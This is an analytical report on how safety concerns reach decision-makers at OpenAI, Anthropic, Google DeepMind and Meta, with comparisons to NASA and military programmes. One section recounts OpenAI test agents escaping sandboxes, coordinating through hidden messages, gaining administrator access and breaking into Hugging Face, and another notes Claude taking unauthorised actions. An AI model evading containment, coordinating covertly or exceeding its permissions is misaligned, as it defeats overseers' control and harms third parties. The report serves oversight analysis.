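Share prices also measure harm to a bank's owners, who bear much of the loss from a bad trade. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so a board that looks after shareholders has less reason to prevent it. Even in banking, where owners stood to lose a lot, Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis. They suspect that boards had pushed for risks that investors wanted at the time.

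## OpenAI's changing lines between product, research and safety

OpenAI has moved its safety staff between reporting lines several times since 2023. As with NASA, this allows a comparison of one organisation under different arrangements. The comparison is rough because, over the same period, OpenAI grew from fewer than 800 employees to about 4,500 and its models became far more capable.

### The board that dismissed the chief executive

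In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and its strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman held commercial authority. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led research and sat on the board.

Some directors already had a difficult relationship with Altman. Helen Toner had co-written a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had berated her for it. Sutskever had compiled secret memos, which the New Yorker later used in an investigation. According to Tech Brew, the magazine alleged that Altman had repeatedly neglected safety commitments he championed in public.

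On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, called for his return. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and Sutskever lost their board seats.

OpenAI's staff defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the company by threatening to leave, much as physicists at Los Alamos had stopped the Army from running their laboratory by threatening to stay away. The board had the legal power to act but had not persuaded the staff it depended on, many of whom also had a financial stake in the business. The episode is a poor test of whether staff would side with a safety warning, because the board never told them of a specific danger.

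### Superalignment and its computing budget

A few months earlier, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power, which AI researchers need to run experiments.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured later, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If a company has 100 units when it makes such a promise and 400 a year later, the team is still owed 20 units in total, which is 5% of the new amount.

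Fortune later reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's explanation that safety had lost out to products. Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. So they had heard his concern, but it did not change their decisions enough to keep him.

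Superalignment had its own staff and leaders, including OpenAI's chief scientist. But other people decided how much computing power it received, much as NASA's programme managers decided how many safety engineers to pay for.

More departures followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left by August 2024. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. Kokotajlo's estimate does not show why each person left.

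OpenAI closed two more teams in the next two years. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after running into limits on what he could publish. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

### A board committee that can delay releases

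Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board less than ten days after dissolving Superalignment. Altman was one of the committee's four members, who The Information noted made up half of the board at the time. As chief executive, he was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

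The committee gained a firmer legal position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, has tracked them.

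Under those terms, directors deciding on safety or security must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' profits. The committee is part of the Foundation's board and can require the company to add safeguards or stop a release.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders approve or reject them. The group resembles the Aerospace Corporation, whose written advice an Air Force commander could ignore. Only the committee of OpenAI's board has something close to a veto.

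The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of the committee's influence than a written policy, because concerns that reached the committee changed release dates. But Kolter's published testimony leaves out which models he meant and how long the delays lasted. The length matters because a company may accept a three-day delay without complaint but fight a three-month one.

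Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee the company properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. A committee without its own staff depends on the company for test results. Dessein's model suggests that this dependence puts someone who can only say yes or no in a weak position, although Kolter's committee can at least ask for more data.

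In September 2026 every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those directors were responsible both for the company's commercial success and for overseeing its safety decisions. Two recently appointed directors also run businesses that are major OpenAI customers. The Foundation's stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation almost $2 billion. Its directors presumably know this, although they must ignore it when they make decisions about safety.

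The restructuring terms required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then worked on testing AI models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano knows enough to question a technical briefing, but he can't do the work of a staff of analysts.

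### A separate head of products

In 2025 OpenAI divided authority more clearly. Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart, became head of applications. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ran business and daily operations. Mark Chen became chief research officer. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman asked him to advance both capability and safety, and to "tightly integrate research and product development".

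Altman weakened the split between commercial and research authority when he asked Chen, his head of research, to help turn research into products faster. Chen was also responsible for both capability and safety, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason not to combine the two.

It is hard to tell whether safety suffered, because little is public about how Simo and Chen settled disagreements over releases. Critics claimed that one release from this period, GPT-5.3-Codex, violated California's AI safety laws. That dispute is about whether OpenAI followed the rules, and it does not show whether anyone inside the company had objected.

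The arrangement also didn't last long. In spring 2026 Simo took medical leave, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over products. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, the heads of strategy, finance and revenue split responsibility for business and operations. Simo stepped down in July. Brockman kept products and also took charge of how OpenAI sells them.

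### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In March 2026 OpenAI put safety under the research organisation and security under Brockman. From the spring, Brockman was responsible for both products and security. Safety and security overlap when an AI model attacks computer systems during a test, because safety staff study why the model misbehaves and security staff have to stop it.

That happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. The agents found ways around both restrictions, left each other messages on an internal server and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test.

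The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Not For Private Gain and press reports of the reorganisation.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Safety moves under research, security under Brockman | |
| 12 May | | Left their first message for each other |
| Late May | A team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access | Reached the internet |
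| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the test and advise that stopping it is not required | Had gained administrator access to the server a day earlier |
| 4–7 July | The server fails, the security team repairs it and testing resumes | Overloaded the server |
| 8 July | | Regained internet access and rebuilt the message board |
| 10 July | Wired reports the merger of safety and research and the departure of the head of safety systems | Found passwords for Hugging Face accounts |
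| 11–12 July | | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, links it to the break-in and discloses its role | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster |

The message board began about two months before news of the merger, so the merger can't have started the agents' behaviour. The order of events doesn't show that the March arrangement caused it either. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure the same week the agents rebuilt the board, but there is no evidence that the two events are connected.

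OpenAI acknowledged that the warning from late May did not reach the leaders who handled the server failure in July. They repaired the server without understanding that agents had been using it to cooperate. In terms of the four stages of being heard, somebody noticed the problem, but the warning did not reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI has not named the team that noticed, so we can't tell whether the warning got lost between the safety and security organisations or within one of them.

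The 27 June advice was a different kind of failure because staff had connected the activity to the test and still let it continue. It looks very bad in hindsight, but we don't know what else the staff had seen or how often earlier alarms had proved harmless.

OpenAI also had software that read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company found that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the version in use in late August, after weeks of improvements, so the earlier version might have done worse. Even so, with automatic alerts, warning the security team would have depended less on another team recognising the importance of what it saw and passing it on.

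### The case for and against placing safety inside research

Under the July merger, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research who led alignment work, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Chen explained the change to staff in a memo that Maxwell Zeff of Wired obtained.

Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Under this view, a safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch is involved too late to do much good.

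For example, the engineer with the faulty filter found the fault two weeks before a release and needed five weeks to repair it. If the engineer had worked with the people training the model, they might have found the fault months earlier and fixed it in a few days. The head of research would then have had little reason to resist.

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, some outside experts told The Information that keeping safety researchers apart could create an us-versus-them dynamic with the rest of the research staff. Researchers may share fewer early results with colleagues they see as inspectors, a disadvantage similar to the one NASA's safety staff faced.

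According to The Next Web, critics of the 2026 merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. If Jain's staff find a fault that would delay a model, their complaint goes to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Glaese has a background in alignment, so she may well take the complaint seriously. But a successor who cared mainly about capability would have the same power over the safety staff.

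Both arguments can be right about different faults. Suppose a model has ten serious faults. Safety staff inside research find eight of them early, and their managers repair the six that don't threaten the release date. Staff in a separate office find only five, and find them late, but can insist on repairing them all. The team inside research gets more faults repaired, but the two known faults it leaves alone are the ones that take longest to fix, and they may be the most dangerous.

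Chen's reason for the merger also strengthens the critics' argument. Faster releases make early coordination more useful, but they also put more pressure on whoever decides whether to delay a release. NASA faced a similar choice between knowledge and independence when it redesigned its technical authority in 2006.

OpenAI's history offers little evidence that making a safety team separate helps by itself. Superalignment was separate and still could not secure its computing power. Separation might work better with a protected budget and the power to refuse, but none of the teams OpenAI closed seems to have had both. OpenAI could also have placed most safety staff inside research and left a smaller group outside it to decide on exceptions.

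### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. Constantin (2026), who had based *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* on the report, added the denial to her article and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial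 Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that different people are responsible for different subjects, so they disagree partly about what counts as a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a full view of the risks. That could matter if a model is moderately worrying in several areas, because each specialist might judge their own part acceptable. OpenAI says Jain is responsible for combining the specialists' assessments. The Safety Advisory Group should also do this before a release.

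In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, listed the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems as separate posts. OpenAI's reply in August named only Jain above the specialists. If the separate preparedness post has gone, OpenAI has one fewer senior person who works mainly on catastrophic risk. The company could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing who does that job and how many staff they have.

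### The August training pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause applied to its latest models intended for release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

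The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company attributed the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in.

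The pause came at a bad time commercially. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion, compared with more than $65 billion at its rival Anthropic, according to TIME figures in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Altman told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". But work on customer products continued, so the pause mostly disrupted research at first. OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause, and we don't know whether anyone argued against it.

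Safety concerns changed a decision here, but only after another company had been attacked and publicly disclosed the attack. By then OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful, because a second break-in could have brought more lawsuits and driven away customers.

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during development if a model reached the Critical level, but did not specify them. OpenAI had planned to update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain criticised the company for working out the safeguards only when it needed them. The Navy had the same difficulty with the steering software on its Virginia-class submarines. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after announcing that it was still on hold.

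OpenAI's new monitoring rules may outlast the pause. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

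The rule mainly helps with dangers the monitor can recognise. The research team also helps decide whether an alarm is false, and may not want to interrupt its own work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a future head of research could be tempted to narrow that coverage. The company has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which matters because a quick restart can undo much of the benefit of a pause.

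### A resignation, a lawsuit and the leaders in December 2026

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Both statements could be true, since a company can pause a training run and still have staff who feel that managers don't listen to them.

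On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The case may reveal who saw the warnings of May and June and what they did about them. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its work from inside.

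The company's senior business staff had also changed. In August Brockman told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months in the job, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Lightcap and the head of ethics left in the same month. One source told Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that the changes were an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The most recent reports and announcements give the following leaders:

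| Area | Leader | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Products and sales strategy | Greg Brockman, president | November 2026 |
| Revenue | Dali Rajic, who replaced Dresser | August 2026 |
| Research | Mark Chen, chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | July and September 2026 |
| Safety | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as head of safety under her | July and August 2026 |
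| Board oversight of safety | Zico Kolter, chair of the Foundation's safety committee | Autumn 2026 |

If the engineer with the faulty filter worked at OpenAI under this arrangement, the report would normally go to Jain, then Glaese, then probably Chen. Brockman, who is responsible for product, reports to Altman, as The Information noted in July. Any disagreement that research and product could not settle would therefore go to Altman. If Chen and Brockman agreed to release the model, the engineer would have to rely on the Safety Advisory Group or Kolter's committee learning of the fault some other way.

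## Founder control, trustees and parent companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

At OpenAI, safety staff work under the head of research, and a part-time committee of directors can delay a release. At three other labs, the people who build the models work under different authorities. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, has a trust and a group of founders in that role. Google DeepMind has a parent company, and Meta's AI researchers work for a founder who holds most of the shareholders' votes.

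### Who controls Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who once led research at OpenAI, is Anthropic's chief executive. His sister, Daniela Amodei, is the president and has largely run the business side. She also chairs the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. She therefore leads the board that oversees a chief executive she works for. The two may disagree frankly in private, but the arrangement is poorly suited to serve as a check on him.

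Two special shares matter more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the directors. Seven co-founders will jointly hold the other, which Anthropic will issue just before the share sale closes. It will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

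If the founders can't reach a majority, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. They lose that share once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The founders' vote should make it easier to delay a model, because shareholders who dislike the cost can't outvote them. But the vote would protect impatient leaders just as well, as would the eight-year term at Naval Reactors. Each founder also has money at stake, with about 240 million ordinary shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, those shares would be worth roughly $20 billion, or $4 billion after the founder gives away the pledged 80%.

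The trustees have the least to gain from speed of anyone in this structure. In October there were four, with a fifth seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, because none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they would need someone else to tell them that a model was dangerous.

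The trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been vacant since May, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the vacancy.

Other people can also override the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a supermajority of shareholders that can check the trustees, with the required size increasing over time. Fortune (2026) reported that such a supermajority could end the arrangement, and Mowshowitz read the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, so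 outsiders could not check the exact terms.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's rules on catastrophic risk are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted voluntarily in 2023. The policy establishes a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and ensures that work under it has enough resources.

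Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's specialists write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and collect criticism of the draft from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the criticism after that decision.

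On paper this resembles the Navy's rule that a programme manager can't proceed without the technical authority's approval. The officer has to approve, so a refusal ought to stop a model. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't specify who the officer reports to, who sets their pay or who can dismiss them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist will understand the models and be hard to ignore, but may also want the next model as much as anyone in the company.

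Anthropic might conclude that AI models across the industry are very risky, but justify continuing partly because its own models add little to a danger that rivals would create anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a Risk Report, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the report, which gives the trust something close to a veto. The trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers.

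### The 2026 changes to the policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then rewrote the policy, which now commits it to delays in only two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, in which case Anthropic must match them.

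Anthropic argued that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the field to careless ones. This is a serious argument, since the public is exposed to every company's models. But accepting it removes the promise to pause when that promise would be hardest to keep, in a close race against rivals with weak safeguards. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Any company has that freedom, and a worried employee could not cite it as a commitment to pause.

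The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can object to a weaker rule but can block it only by replacing directors. The chief executive, who is responsible for the company's growth, also helps write its safety requirements, an arrangement that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had warned against at NASA.

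Later changes strengthened one check and weakened another. In April the trust gained its powers over outside review. In July Anthropic narrowed its promise of unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive. The others still get a version with few redactions. Two hundred is still a lot of readers for a secret document, and some of them may notice a mistake that the executives missed.

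### An outside correction and a resignation

Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, according to a November review by METR, a non-profit evaluator with six staff who have employee-like access to Anthropic. In a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

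The error matters because a doubling of the rate of progress is close to the policy's test for a "highly capable" model. Meeting that test makes the two commitments to delay relevant. It also obliges Anthropic to get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of a Risk Report. The chief executive and the officer make the final judgement on each report, so a report that understates the pace can postpone their own obligations. Nothing suggests that they understated it deliberately, and the pace of research is hard to measure.

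METR published its estimate on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests that METR had some influence but doesn't prove it. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers go faster.

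Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). Anthropic staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously. They can also choose to report to an executive who does not work for the scaling officer, or to a director if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

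None of this was designed for an objection like Coxon's. An employee who thinks the company is breaking its policy can file a report, but one who thinks the policy permits something reckless has no breach to report. Leo Szilard had a similar problem in 1945, when he questioned the purpose of the Manhattan Project through the people running it. Coxon could at least speak in public, and the resignation drew a lot of attention to the risks. Amodei called for slower AI development the same month, but the order of events alone doesn't show whether one led to the other.

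### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay.

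Anthropic had also slowed down in the summer, that time after Claude took unauthorised actions. It paused some training while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the isolated environments where models run. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's leaders have therefore shown that they will give up product work for safety, at least for a while. Some people in the industry credited an open letter for the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported.

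The November decision was also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company needs better models to sell. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow its research unless the whole industry did, but a month later it delayed a model on its own.

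How much the delay achieved depends on its purpose. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

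Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, which helps explain the gap. If researchers use that time to find better training methods, the January run starts from a better design and makes up much of the lost time. Lifland expects a longer delay from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The forecast measures only time, so it doesn't count the security benefit if the extra weeks stop someone from stealing the weights, which could matter far more than a three-day delay.

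Under the policy, the chief executive and the scaling officer were the obvious people to order the delay. Amodei wrote that "we" decided, without naming anyone else. The other people with power over Anthropic had fewer options:

| Who | Could they have forced the delay? | Could they have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling officer | Probably, by refusing to approve the training run | Not clear from the policy |
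| Board | Yes, by instructing or replacing the chief executive | Yes, in the same way |
| Trust | Only through its directors, unless the policy required its approval | Only through its directors |
| Founders | Not by themselves, as their special vote does not cover the trust's directors | Not by themselves |
| Outside shareholders | No | Not in six weeks |

The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's chief executive was willing to slow down, but weak evidence that anyone could force an unwilling one to. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. His own belief would probably count most. Hyman Rickover might have approved of making one person so clearly responsible, but Anthropic depends on later chief executives being equally cautious.

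### Google DeepMind's bid for autonomy

Google bought DeepMind, an independent London laboratory, in 2014. The founders had negotiated for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, but Google never published the board's membership. The founders then spent years seeking more legal independence. One idea was a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

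DeepMind's founders were in a weak bargaining position because they had already sold the company to Google, and research on their scale needed Google's computers and money. Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019 alone. By contrast, the physicists who kept the Army from running Los Alamos set their conditions before they joined.

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, took charge of the new Google DeepMind and reported to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet. Hassabis had wanted distance from Google's business, but he became responsible for Gemini, one of its most important products. Google DeepMind built the Gemini models for Google's products, and in October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app moved into it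 too.

Google DeepMind has two internal safety bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs have been Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very capable AI. Of the three, King appears to have the job that depends least on revenue or research speed, but she shares the chair with an executive who helps run the whole laboratory.

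Google's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework assigns "appropriate" corporate bodies to approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. It lists both councils and a compliance council at Google as examples, but does not rank them or explain what happens if one refuses and the product's managers appeal. Since Hassabis reports to Pichai, Pichai would presumably decide an unresolved dispute, and he is also responsible for Google's revenue.

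In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, because they thought the chatbot made dangerous statements. Their director removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people who spoke to the New York Times for *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023). The director replied that she had corrected mistakes and added other risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead. Google released Bard that month.

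The reviewers' concern reached their director but seems to have gone no further in its original form. If the director was right about their role, their job was to describe risks, and they had no standing to ask for a delay. Bard did not cause a disaster, so releasing it may have been reasonable. This happened before the merger, and Google has since written more detailed rules, but there is no public example of either council stopping a model Google wanted to release.

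Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are above Pichai and together hold about half of Alphabet's votes. A controlling founder can want speed as much as a sales manager does. In early 2025, for example, Brin urged Gemini staff to work about 60 hours a week and complained that Google's products had too many filters.

### Meta's laboratory and its product groups

Meta set up a separate research laboratory, now called FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Its researchers published their work openly and had a lot of freedom to choose their subjects, while other teams turned AI into products. This separated research and commercial authority fairly cleanly, but the researchers had no special power over what the product teams released.

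The distance then shrank. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, moved FAIR closer to the group that built AI products. After a disappointing model release in April 2025, he reorganised the whole effort. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took over a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which contained both FAIR and the product teams. In August Meta divided it into four groups:

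- a small laboratory under Wang to build the most capable models
- FAIR, for longer-term research
- products and applied research
- computing infrastructure

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared Wang's laboratory. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company. He believed that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he disagreed with how Meta was spending its money.

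When LeCun left, Meta lost a senior scientist who could question its technical strategy. That kind of scrutiny is useful, but LeCun has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and he would probably not have asked Meta to delay a launch because of catastrophic risk. FAIR's independence protected research from product deadlines but gave users little protection.

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, is stricter than that history might suggest. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk enough, Meta is supposed to stop developing it. At the next risk level down, Meta should not release the model. Research and product teams review the evidence, with other specialists if necessary, and a leadership team approves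 the release or asks for more work. The framework does not name the members of that team or create a separate safety officer with a veto.

Reviewers outside the product line can fail too. Meta's internal rules for its chatbots permitted them to have romantic conversations with children. The company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, offer false medical info* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

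Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and holds about 61% of the votes, so shareholders can't replace the directors without his agreement. Meta has no body like Anthropic's trust, which can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. If Zuckerberg wants to release a model, people inside the company who object can only try to persuade him or threaten to resign.

### Can anyone without a stake in speed stop a release?

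| Company | Who might stop a release | Are they free of revenue and research targets? | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The scaling officer, or the trust through its directors | Trustees yes; the officer may not be | How the officer is paid and assessed, and what happens if the officer and chief executive disagree |
| Google DeepMind | Its two safety councils and Google's compliance council | Some members may be | Full membership, past refusals and how appeals work |
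| Meta | A leadership team, and in the end Zuckerberg | Nobody with that freedom has a published power to refuse | The team's members and any past refusals |

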